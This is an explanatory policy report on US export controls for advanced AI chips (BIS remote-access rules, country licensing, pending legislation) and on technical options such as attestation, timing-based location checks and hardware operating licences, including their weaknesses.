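The headquarters test also does not settle whether the rules cover a company owned by people in China but headquartered elsewhere. For example, two people who live in Beijing might own an AI company outright and have its head office in Singapore. The company has no parent and is not headquartered in China, but the data centre is still supposed to check for ownership or control by people in China. BIS wanted these checks to stop companies from escaping the rules through restructurings and spin-offs, and Holland & Knight thinks BIS appears to be reading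 "ultimate parent" broadly enough to include control. A careful operator would treat the Singapore company as covered until BIS clarifies the point.

### Existing services and recommender systems

Data centres have 90 days, ending on 17 February 2027, to obtain licences for their existing services to restricted companies. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stresses that BIS must have granted the licence by then, so applying is not enough. An operator that files in January is therefore relying on BIS to decide before the deadline.

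The deadline applies to data centres that supplied a "significant volume" of computing power before the rule took effect, but the rule does not define that term. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) suggests that it probably includes anything above 12,000,000 TPP, which is a sensible guess. WilmerHale points out that BIS also does not identify which prohibition the licence would lift, which is a more awkward problem. The stated penalty for missing the deadline is "future export restrictions", which would hurt a cloud company that needs to buy chips next year much more than one that plans to run its current machines until they wear out.

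BIS exempts commercial recommender systems because it reasons that they do not pose the same threat to national security, but the exemption applies only if the exporter files a report with BIS. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. Anything that generates text, images, audio, video or software does not qualify.

The exemption matters commercially because recommendation is one of the biggest uses of AI chips at companies like ByteDance. It is also the hardest part of the rule for an outsider to check. A company could rank videos on a cluster by day and train a language model on the same chips at night, and the report to BIS would be the same.

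### How operators might stay below the threshold

Access counts toward the 12,000,000 whether it comes from one data centre or from several "linked" ones, meaning sites with a digital connection that lets them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting capacity across several sites. That is right for sites that work together, but sites that share nothing do not fit the definition, so an operator willing to give up pooling its capacity might still avoid the threshold this way.

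Lawyers are less sure whether an operator must add up the access of separate customers. Suppose a cloud company rents 100 H100s to each of 20 unrelated Chinese start-ups. Each has about 1.6 million TPP, far below the threshold, but together they have 31.7 million. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds the rule unclear on whether to combine them. WilmerHale describes the count as covering the access that restricted companies receive, in the plural, which points toward combining them. If their access is combined, the rule limits a provider's whole Chinese business. Otherwise it limits only what one company can do with rented chips, and a provider with many small customers is unaffected.

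Some clouds don't allocate a fixed number of chips to each customer. If a customer can draw on a pool of 10,000 chips but uses 50 at a time, it is unclear whether that customer has "access" to 50 or 10,000. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advises operators to choose a counting method and document it. This is reasonable, but operators can still count differently from one another until BIS objects.

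Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves restricted customers from the rest. A separate site would make counting easier and keep work for Chinese customers off the machines that serve everyone else. But it can trigger an older rule, the 2023 licence requirement for exports of advanced chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China or another restricted country (section 744.23).

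In the November text BIS asserts that the words "for an entity" have always covered a company that is the main remote user of a data centre, with more than half of its computing power. Two cases show how the rules interact:

- A Chinese company rents 800 H100s in a data centre that has 10,000. It uses 8% of the site, so the older rule does not apply, but 12.7 million TPP is over the new threshold.
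- A Chinese company rents 600 H100s in a data centre that has 1,000. At 9.5 million TPP it is under the new threshold, but it uses 60% of the site and falls under the older rule.

An operator that moved its one large Chinese customer into a dedicated building of 700 chips would avoid the new section but violate the old one. If three Chinese customers shared the building equally, none would use more than half of the chips, but it is unknown whether BIS would accept that arrangement. A customer could more simply rent 700 H100s from each of several unrelated providers. Each provider would stay below the threshold, and a KYC check at one would not reveal the customer's rentals from the others.

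BIS applies its interpretation of the older rule to the past three years, though many operators had reason to interpret the rule differently. In 2009 BIS advised that supplying computing power through the cloud was not subject to export controls, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. On 31 May 2026 it issued guidance that the headquarters test applies worldwide, as described in Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, that guidance let bona fide data-centre operators keep using chips they already had until further notice. BIS now wants companies that broke the older rule, under its interpretation, to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "significant but contestable", and some lawyers also question whether BIS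 had the authority for parts of the new rule.

### Five countries with their own requirement

The November rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, whatever the buyer intends to do with them. BIS considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable. It will review applications case by case. The National Law Review lists each country's own export controls and its cooperation with BIS on enforcement among the factors. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list. BIS also threatens import restrictions and other penalties against governments that tolerate evasion.

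Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this licence requirement if the supplier reports each month who bought which chips, how many, their TPP and where they went. An American cloud company can therefore import a thousand B300s into Johor if its supplier files these reports, while a Malaysian competitor there has to wait for a licence. BIS presumably trusts companies that it can punish in the United States. The exemption does not let the American company rent the chips to Alibaba, because section 744.24 still applies.

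For the five countries, this is less precise than the threshold, which also makes it easier to enforce. Customs officers can see where a crate is going but not who will log in to the servers six months later. The rule burdens harmless local buyers, such as a Brazilian university that wants eight chips and has no American parent.

### Selling H200s to China

BIS has also allowed some sales of advanced chips into China itself. The main case is Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 but more memory. Until January 2026, BIS presumed it would refuse licences for such chips. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for certain chips but kept it for faster ones.

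The conditions protect American buyers as well as American security. Applicants must show that foundries will not divert capacity from US customers, and shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the volume shipped to customers in the United States. If American customers had received 400,000 H200s, customers in China and Macau could receive up to 200,000. The ceiling stops rising once American customers move on to newer chips, so it becomes more restrictive as the product ages.

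The Chinese buyer must also screen out remote users whom US rules bar. PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* adds that exporters have to give BIS a list of intended remote users in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries, and that a US laboratory independent of the parties must test the chips. So BIS was regulating remote access through licence conditions ten months before it wrote a general rule. Both the conditions and the rule have the same weakness, because a company in China does the screening and US officials have little means of checking it.

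Few licensed sales of advanced chips to China are happening. Eastland reported on 4 December 2026 that Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s and had told investors to expect no revenue from China, though it made $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October.

China also restricts the use of foreign chips. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Two months later, Reuters reported that new data-centre projects with any state funding could use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, while officials would decide on projects further along case by case.

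Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and policy may have changed since. They describe a different kind of test, based on who pays for a data centre and who made the chip. A private Chinese company could fail the American test and pass the Chinese one. If it had taken a state subsidy, it could hold a US licence for chips it was not allowed to install. China's aim was to build up its own chip industry, so Washington has reason to doubt how much leverage an H200 licence gives it.

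### The AI Overwatch Act

Agencies adopted most of these arrangements and can withdraw them, as happened with the Diffusion Rule. Congress is trying to write some of them into law. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported in July that Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had placed the AI Overwatch Act in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. Pressure grew in the autumn after reports that US officials suspected a former Megaspeed executive with close ties to Nvidia's chief executive of working for Chinese intelligence, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

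The Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. BIS already presumes it will deny licences for those chips, so little would change at first, but a president who wanted to sell them could no longer simply tell BIS to change its policy. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* adds that the Act would give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to export rules. The H200 is a generation older than Blackwell, so the 18-month block would seem not to affect H200 licensing.

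The Act also has provisions to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips remotely in overseas data centres. Both it and the Chip Security Act are due to be part of the final defence bill, but Eastland reported on 4 December 2026 that Congress had not yet released or passed the final text. Lobbyists for Nvidia, with White House support, got a related measure removed from the previous year's defence bill, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

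Cloud companies in Johor and elsewhere need licences by 17 February 2027 to keep their large Chinese customers under the rule. Congress may still replace the rule's threshold, and BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

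## How can software show which chip is where, and in whose hands?

Most of what US officials know about an exported chip comes from documents that sellers and data centres supply. Software can replace some of that paperwork by verifying the chip's identity and by timing its reply to a message, which gives the maximum distance between the chip and the sender. Neither check identifies the company using the chip.

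### Proving which chip is answering

Suppose an inspector from BIS visits a data hall in Johor that should hold a thousand Nvidia B200s. Serial-number stickers are weak evidence that the chips are there, since the men in the Supermicro case allegedly put copied stickers on dummy servers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using the stickers as a first screen, then running attestation on some powered-on chips.

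The inspector's laptop sends each chip a random number, gets back a signed fingerprint of the chip's firmware and settings, and makes four checks on the reply.

| Check | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The signature covers the random number and fits the chip's public key | The reply is new and comes from a holder of this key | Whether somebody copied the key out of the chip |
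| Nvidia has certified that key | Nvidia made a chip with this key | Who has bought the chip since |
| Nvidia has not revoked the certificate | Nvidia knows of no reason to distrust the key | Leaks that nobody has reported |
| The fingerprint matches one that Nvidia has approved | The chip is running approved firmware | What work it does, and for whom |

A dummy server has no key, so it fails the check immediately. Commercial services can run such checks remotely. Intel (2026) describes one that attests Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips together with the protected virtual machine that uses them, so a cloud customer can confirm that its data is going to genuine hardware.

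Linking a chip to a company requires a registry, which could record who bought each chip and where they installed it. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compares such a registry to the registers that mobile networks use. Every phone sends an identification number when it connects, and the network turns away phones listed as stolen.

Phones are easier to track than AI chips, because a phone is of little use without a network, while an AI chip can work for years without connecting to anything outside its building. The registry would also be wrong if another company took over the racks and nobody updated it, because the chips' signed replies would stay the same.

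### Timing the reply

In delay-based location verification, landmark servers at known locations send a chip a short message and time the reply. Light covers 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km in optical fibre. If the reply arrives after 4 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 1,200 km there and back, so the chip is within 600 km of the server, or within about 400 km if the signal went through fibre all the way.

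maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

A GPS receiver would be far more precise than timing, but owners could fool it. IAPS cites researchers who spent about $200 building a device that fakes GPS signals. Satellite signals also often don't reach the inside of a data centre. Timing needs no antenna, and a firmware update would probably be enough to add it to recent chips.

IAPS gives the example of a Japanese company that installs a chip in Tokyo when the nearest landmark server is in Osaka. Messages between the two cities take 4.665 milliseconds one way on average. At fibre speed, that puts the chip within 933 km of Osaka, which rules out China. If the company resells the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the one-way time rises to 24.24 milliseconds and the limit to 4,848 km. The chip could then be in China, so officials have a reason to investigate.

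Tokyo is only about 400 km from Osaka, a distance that light in fibre covers in 2 milliseconds. Indirect cable routes and network equipment account for the rest of the delay, and they can make a chip fail the check even when its reported location is true. A cautious checker would use the speed of light in a vacuum, because a radio or laser link can be faster than fibre. That raises the Tokyo chip's maximum possible distance from Osaka to 1,400 km. Shanghai is about 1,360 km from Osaka, so the checker could no longer rule it out. IAPS thought the stricter calculation might fail more than half of the chips that it should clear.

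The remedy is to use a server closer to the chip. This is fairly easy in Southeast Asia, because Hainan, the nearest large Chinese territory, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore. A server in Singapore could confirm that a chip is outside Hainan and mainland China if the chip answers within about 13 milliseconds, even if signals travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. Chips in Johor, just across the strait, should be close enough to answer in time.

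### What an owner can fake

An owner can easily delay a chip's replies by holding them back or sending them on a detour, but this only makes the chip look further away. A smuggler who wants a chip in Shenzhen to look as if it were in Singapore needs the replies to arrive sooner, and no signal can travel faster than light.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) calls round-trip time "one-sided evidence". A quick reply proves that the chip is close, but a slow reply proves almost nothing, because networks are often slow for reasons other than distance. IAPS found that messages between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than messages between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is nine times as far from Seoul. Location checks therefore have to require proof that a chip is in a permitted place, since a slow reply can't prove that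 it is in China.

Congestion can only add time, so a checker can send several messages and keep the fastest result. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an unsigned proposal that builds on the IAPS report of the same name, recommends sending about 20.

All this applies to the maximum distance. Many systems also estimate a likely position by learning how fast messages usually travel in a region and combining results from several servers. This estimate is more precise but easier to manipulate. An owner can shift it by delaying replies to only some servers. IAPS cites a 2010 experiment that shifted an estimated position by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of going undetected.

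An owner can also lease dark fibre, unused cable with no other traffic, so that replies arrive sooner than the system expects. IAPS priced a line between Kaliningrad, in Russia, and Gdansk, about 100 km away in Poland, at $7,800 to $117,000 a month, which anyone with a large cluster to hide could afford. An attacker could also break into the landmark servers. In another experiment that IAPS cites, attackers who controlled a third of the servers shifted the estimated location by about 700 km.

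The most damaging attack would be to copy a chip's private key, because a laptop in Singapore could then answer for a chip in Shenzhen. Most AI chips rely on the server's ordinary processor to relay network messages, and the unsigned proposal requires that this processor be unable to copy the AI chip's credentials or use them remotely. Otherwise the timing would show only where the ordinary processor is, and the AI chip could be anywhere.

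Some researchers want to identify chips by tiny manufacturing differences, which are harder to copy than a key. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) explores this approach, and El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) describes an experiment that produced unique identifiers for Nvidia H200s. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* combines such a fingerprint with timing, for rented chips that offer no attestation.

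### Accuracy, servers and cost

Few public tests have used AI chips. Avellar and Grunewald mention a successful but rudimentary prototype on the H100. Most accuracy figures come from tests that located ordinary machines on the internet, usually with nobody trying to cheat. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), a method designed to tolerate some dishonest servers, located machines to within 100 km across much of the area tested. According to the unsigned proposal, that accuracy would take 450 landmark servers in the United States, and a European study it cites achieved it with 80.

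IAPS also cites methods with a median error below 10 km where servers are dense. But according to El Español, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) think such a system could hardly do better than about 20 km, even in the best conditions. Either figure is enough to tell Malaysia from China, though not always to tell neighbouring data centres apart. A 20 km error could confuse Hong Kong with Shenzhen, but US chip rules treat both as China.

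Cost estimates have risen. In 2024 IAPS expected several dozen servers to be enough, each costing $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run, for a total of less than $1 million over several years. In 2026 Avellar and Grunewald estimated up to $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Even at IAPS's highest running cost, $2.5 million a year would run almost 400 servers, so the later estimate seems to assume much denser coverage. Both estimates are small compared with the profits of the big chipmakers, so cost is a weak argument against the idea.

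CSET found timing more cost-effective than physical inspections. Its researchers, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, recommend a timing system supplemented by a small number of inspections. The two work well together because inspectors can use the timing system to see which chips have stopped responding.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already sells chips that can do much of this. In December 2025 it was privately demonstrating a location feature that combined attestation with the time chips took to reply to Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. The feature became part of Fleet Intelligence, a service that NVIDIA (2026) presents mainly as a way for operators to monitor large numbers of chips. Operators install an open-source program on their servers that reads data about the chips, including their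 location, and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service.

At first, operators could choose whether to take part. Jacobs concluded in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the service was unlikely to do much against smuggling, since a smuggler could decline. The software also cannot switch a chip off.

Nvidia has since made it harder to decline. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that cloud companies there had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings preferred access to scarce chips. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States must install Fleet Intelligence. The announcement came a day before a series of congressional hearings on Nvidia's export compliance, according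 to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

The purpose is to verify the identity and location of chips during a BIS audit. Nvidia also promised to inspect customers' sites after delivery. It did not say when the requirement would start or exactly how it would establish location during an audit. It also did not disclose any enforcement procedure or penalty, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia could presumably refuse to sell more chips to a company that ignored the requirement, but it has not publicly committed to doing so.

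Nvidia says the service covers more than 100,000 chips, about half a percent of the world's frontier AI chips by Epoch AI's count. It supports three generations of chips, but TecnoAndroid reports that it offers attestation only for the two newer ones, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. For the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, Nvidia has to rely on unsigned reports from servers that the operator's staff control. Hopper chips can sign attestations, as Intel's service shows, so Nvidia could probably add attestation for them in software.

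The mandate may matter most for chips that don't report. While enrolment was optional, a chip's absence was not evidence of a problem. If a neocloud must enrol every chip it buys, Nvidia can compare its sales records with the chips that report, and each missing serial number needs an explanation. The roughly 50,000 processors missing from Nvidia's count at Megaspeed's sites would show up in that comparison. Tom's Hardware quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that Nvidia had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one". His statement is compatible with the gap, because a count of deployed chips leaves out any that Megaspeed never deployed.

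A smuggler who doesn't run a neocloud can still avoid the mandate, for example by ordering through a reseller in the name of a fake engineering company.

### The Chip Security Act

Nvidia can drop its own policy at any time. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Secretary to require location verification for exported advanced AI chips. As introduced in 2025, it would also require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

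The bill calls for "techniques that are feasible and appropriate" on the date it becomes law, without naming a technology. Timed signals, inspections and statements by companies could all qualify. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says that on-site audits could serve for data centres cut off from the internet. The bill's effect therefore depends heavily on what the Commerce Department accepts. An operator's statement that its chips are still in place would add little to the existing paperwork, while a signed and timed reply would add a lot. *Geographic Attestation Results* (Richardson, 2026), a draft internet standard, proposes a common format for reporting a verified location whatever method produced it, which would suit a law that leaves the method open.

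Opponents feared that the bill would lead to kill switches, which turn a chip off remotely, and geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. The CAIS Action Fund cites a clause that excludes both from the bill's requirements, so a chip that turned up in Shenzhen would trigger a report but keep working. The group adds that location data would go to the companies, which would notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Such assurances also matter to foreign buyers. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could serve as back doors, which Nvidia denies.

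The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously in March 2026, and by November the Senate had put it in its version of the annual defence bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported on 11 November that the Trump administration had discussed the measure with lawmakers but not endorsed it. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach the measure to the still unpassed final package on 3 December, according to Eastland.

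### Is it feasible, and does location matter?

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* described chip companies' resistance to the bill. Their trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, disputed that the checks were feasible enough to require by law, but Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor, said Nvidia itself had acknowledged that they were feasible. Mulligan (2025), in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, also reported that fewer than 500 landmark servers would be enough.

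Foster was right on the basic point, because Nvidia now ships the feature. It is harder to establish whether the feature works against owners who cheat, and data from 100,000 chips cannot show this because their operators chose to enrol.

In May 2025, Joseph Hoefer made a broader case against the bill in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*. He argued that real-time tracking was not feasible at scale, that owners could route location signals through proxies or disable them, and that honest companies would bear the burden while smugglers carried on. Owners can disable the signal, but this makes the chip conspicuous if the checker expects to hear from it. Proxies are much less of a threat to a timing system, because a detour adds delay. Honest companies would face a burden, but it comes less from the cost of the equipment than from false alarms, which depend on how many servers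 the system has and where they are.

Hoefer's best point is that a chip's location means little unless we know who is using it. A chip in Singapore could be running services for a US company or be part of a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China, and its reply time would be the same in both cases.

### Chips that pass or escape the check

A chip cannot respond to a timing check while it is in a crate. Avellar and Grunewald point out that these checks therefore give no information between export and installation, when a smuggler would most want to divert a shipment. The checker would first notice a problem when the chip failed to report from its destination, and only if someone had set a deadline for that report. A chip that a Chinese buyer installs on a network with no outside connection never has to respond.

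Some permitted sites are also isolated, such as laboratories that keep their machines off the internet for security. An authority can check chips at these sites and in warehouses by ordering the owner to deliver a randomly chosen chip to a US embassy at short notice. If an owner had diverted a tenth of its chips, 22 such orders would have about a 90% chance of including at least one missing chip.

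Avellar and Grunewald think owners could cope with this, because data centres already swap out faulty chips. In one group of 1,056 Nvidia chips, operators replaced about 0.45% a year. The embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a replica, so the researchers suggest starting in a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

No version of the location check detects a forbidden user who rents chips at a permitted address. If the reports about Johor are right, the chips Alibaba used there would pass every location test because they never left Malaysia. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that cloud rental supplies two-fifths of China's AI computing power, so China may get at least as much computing power from rental as from smuggling.

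Lucid Computing, a company working on signed location certificates, wants them to show who has access to a chip as well as where it is, according to El Español. The chip can't detect which company is behind a login, so that part of the certificate would presumably rely on the operator's account records, much as BIS's remote-access rule does.

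## How can a chip be made to refuse to run without permission?

A location check can show that a chip has gone missing, but the chip keeps working for whoever has it. Some researchers therefore want chips that run only while they hold a current operating licence. The issuer could then end an operator's permission by not renewing the licence.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a deadman's switch, like the handle that stops a train when the driver lets go. The chip stops by default and runs only while it has recent permission. A shutdown command would have to reach the chip, and a smuggler could block it by running the chip in a shielded room with no internet connection, at a secret address. With a deadman's switch, disconnecting the chip also cuts off the permission it needs to run.

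This also changes who suffers from a fault. A lost "off" command lets a barred company keep its computing power, whereas a lost licence stops a lawful owner's machines. Most of the objections to these designs come from the second possibility.

### Offline licensing in firmware

In January 2024 CNAS and RAND both described operating licences for AI chips. In offline licensing, the chip checks a signed licence without contacting a server. Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) develops a minimal version that manufacturers might be able to add to existing chips by changing only the firmware.

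A licence in this design is a small file containing one chip's identity number, the number of clock cycles the chip may run, and a licence number. A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that paces the chip's circuits. The regulator signs the file with its private key. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles. An H100 runs a little under two billion cycles a second, so the licence would last about six days.

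The firmware looks for a licence when the chip starts. It accepts one only if the signature is genuine, the identity number matches, and the licence number is higher than any it has already used. It then records the licence number, adds the licence's cycles to a meter and lets the chip work. When the meter reaches zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence. If there is none, the chip requests one and does no further computation.

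The lock relies on three security features. The chip must verify its firmware at start-up, because otherwise the owner could load a version without the lock. It also needs rollback protection, which stops the owner from reinstalling an older version that the manufacturer signed before the lock existed. For this, the chip stores a minimum version number that can only go up. It also needs permanent memory that the owner can't rewrite, because an owner who could restore the memory's old contents could use one licence for ever.

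Petrie thought the H100 probably had firmware verification, rollback protection and protected memory. Nvidia's product brief lists the first two, and rollback protection implies some protected memory for the version number. The inference is reasonable, but the brief does not give the amount of free memory. The memory may consist of tiny fuses that a chip can blow but never restore, with perhaps tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence uses up one fuse, a chip with 100 free fuses and a five-year life needs licences that last at least 18 days. Six-day licences would take about 300 fuses. Restarts would use up the fuses faster, because the chip loses the rest of its current licence when it powers off.

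Petrie concedes that a firmware lock is open to physical attack, though repeating the attack on thousands of chips might be difficult and expensive. Tampering with the meter is also hard to prevent in general. If the manufacturer ever signs a faulty firmware release, owners could exploit the fault indefinitely on any chip that has not been updated past that version. Owners could also save up licences and keep running their chips after the regulator stopped issuing them, so the regulator might demand attestation that a chip has used its earlier licences before granting more.

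Manufacturers can load the lock on new chips at the factory, but the owners of chips already sold would have to install it through an update. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of the warranty or of easy approval for future purchases. That would persuade a cloud company that plans to buy more chips, but not someone who bought smuggled chips, so the several hundred thousand already smuggled into China would stay unlocked.

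Petrie guessed that a proof of concept for hardware-enforced licences would take three months, a sturdier version six, and deployment up to a year. Two years later, Ansari still listed them among the mechanisms without a working prototype. The estimate may have been too optimistic, but it is at least as likely that nobody with access to the firmware had a reason to try.

### Thousands of locks in one chip

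The 2025 design moves the lock from firmware into the silicon and repeats it thousands of times. Each copy is a small circuit, called a security block, that controls a minor but necessary operation, such as adding numbers or sending data left or right. If some of these operations fail, the whole calculation comes out wrong. To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

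Each block works independently:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero and the part it controls does not work.
2. The block generates a 128-bit random number.
3. The chip collects the random numbers from all its blocks, and the owner passes them to the authoriser.
4. If the authoriser approves, it signs each number with its private key. The result is a licence that fits only that number.
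5. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer built permanently into the circuit.
6. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
7. The allowance falls by one with each operation. At zero the block stops, and the chip's calculations fail until a new licence arrives.

Each licence works with only one random number, so the owner can't reuse an old licence and the block needs no permanent memory of past ones. The block also contains no secret, so reading the public key out of the silicon doesn't help an attacker forge a signature.

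The circuit that checks signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors a gate, that makes 36,000, and Petrie rounds the whole block up to 40,000. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so the cost of 10,000 blocks is:

10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.5% of the chip

The space the extra circuits need is therefore a minor drawback. Petrie worries more that they could complicate the chip's layout, that a flaw in them could stop lawful work, and that the leading chip designers would have to put in substantial effort.

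The authoriser's workload is larger than the chip's. Petrie works it out for a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two renewals a day:

1,000,000 × 1,000 × 2 = 2 billion licences a day

That is about 23,000 signatures a second, or ten times as many with 10,000 blocks per chip. A modest group of servers could produce them. No official could look at each one, so people would decide which organisations qualify and leave the signing to computers.

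Over five years the authoriser would issue about 3.7 trillion licences. There are 3.4 × 10^38 possible 128-bit numbers, so the chance that a new random number matches an earlier one is about 1 in 10^26. (Petrie's figure is ten times higher because of a slip in the multiplication, which makes no practical difference.)

### What a licence can be tied to

Neither design lets a chip recognise a company, so only the authoriser's records link a chip to a named organisation. Speedmatrix, for example, would apply with its name and a list of its chips, and the authoriser would sign licences for those chips. Petrie suggests that the application could also ask for the location and purpose, and that the owner of an isolated data centre could send it by email. When BIS blacklisted Speedmatrix on 23 November 2026, an authoriser could have stopped renewing its licences that day. If the licences lasted 30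 days, the last machine would have stopped by 23 December, which would also have interrupted the work of any customers who had done nothing wrong.

A limit on the amount of computing is easier, because the allowance is already an amount. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes budgets that count arithmetic operations, so that a large training run would need fresh approval along the way. Suppose each licence allowed a chip 10^20 operations, which an H100 could perform in about 28 hours. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would use up ten rounds of licences before it reached the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. The budget would also count work other than training, so a company that only answered customers' questions would have to keep renewing its licences too.

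An expiry date is hard to enforce on an isolated chip, which needs a clock that its owner can't turn back. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, describes a licence with both a computing budget and an expiry date, which the chip enforces without network contact. Petrie's firmware design counts cycles instead of time, and a chip stored in a warehouse uses none, so a six-day licence could still be valid years later. The security blocks avoid this because powering off erases both the allowance and the random number that a licence has to match.

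Suppose a cloud company in Johor openly sells 1,000 chips to a bank in Jakarta. The bank applies in its own name, and the authoriser checks the bank and updates its records. With security blocks, the chips arrive with no allowance and stay idle until the authoriser approves the bank. With the firmware version, unused licences can pass to the bank with the chips, because each licence names a chip and not an owner. The authoriser could limit this by issuing only a few licences at a time. Either way, the chips are worth little to a buyer whom the authoriser would refuse.

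A secret sale is the harder case. The Johor company could ship the chips to Shenzhen, keep applying in its own name, and forward the licences. In the 2025 design, the random numbers would come back through the company too, and they wouldn't reveal where the chips were. The authoriser needs other evidence, such as surprise inspections or a timed location check before each renewal. Ansari describes a version of the location check called region locking, which disables a chip if its location can't be verified. Al Ramiah and colleagues would also refuse renewal when a chip moves to a prohibited country or turns out to be linked to a barred organisation, but the authoriser has to find that out first.

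### When the connection fails

A hospital that loses its network connection can keep running its chips until their licences expire. Petrie proposes licences that last for days and backup ways to deliver new ones, such as a satellite link or a courier with a storage device. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper on restricting access to AI models, adds that a chip could slow down instead of stopping when its licence expires. But a slowdown mild enough for the hospital to tolerate would do little to deter a smuggler.

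Long validity periods work well while the power stays on, but they fail for the security blocks if a storm cuts both the electricity and the network. When the power returns, every block starts at zero with a new random number, which nobody could have signed in advance. Chips with the firmware lock could restart from licences stored on site.

Petrie sketches another kind of block that might help. It counts its licences instead of generating random numbers, and records the count in about 2,000 fuses, enough for daily licences over five years. Since the authoriser could predict the next number, it could in principle sign licences in advance for the hospital to keep in a safe. However, an operator that was later barred could also keep running on its saved licences.

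How much the outage objection matters depends on the purpose of the lock. A thief gains little from two weeks' use of a stolen chip, so an authoriser concerned with smuggling can issue long licences, and the objection mostly disappears. Petrie also considers emergencies, such as the discovery that a common way of developing AI produces dangerous systems. Two weeks could be far too long to wait then, and shorter licences would make outages a concern again.

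### Stolen and destroyed keys

Anyone who steals the authoriser's private key can sign unlimited licences. In the firmware design, the manufacturer could replace the matching public key through an update, though holders of smuggled chips would not install it. In the 2025 design, the public key is built into the silicon, so the theft would permanently unlock the affected chips. The firmware design is also vulnerable to theft of the manufacturer's signing key, which could be used to produce genuine-looking firmware without the lock.

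Petrie recommends keeping keys in hardened devices, using a separate key for each batch of chips, and requiring several parties to cooperate in signing. Separate keys limit the damage from a stolen key only if the batches are small. If a million chips came in ten batches, one stolen key would unlock 100,000 chips, more than the 64,000 that could be enough to train a leading model. Petrie's own goal is to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips, which would take at least 100 batches in this example. Because the manufacturer fixes the key when it makes the chip, each batch would probably need its own production mask, which would make small batches expensive.

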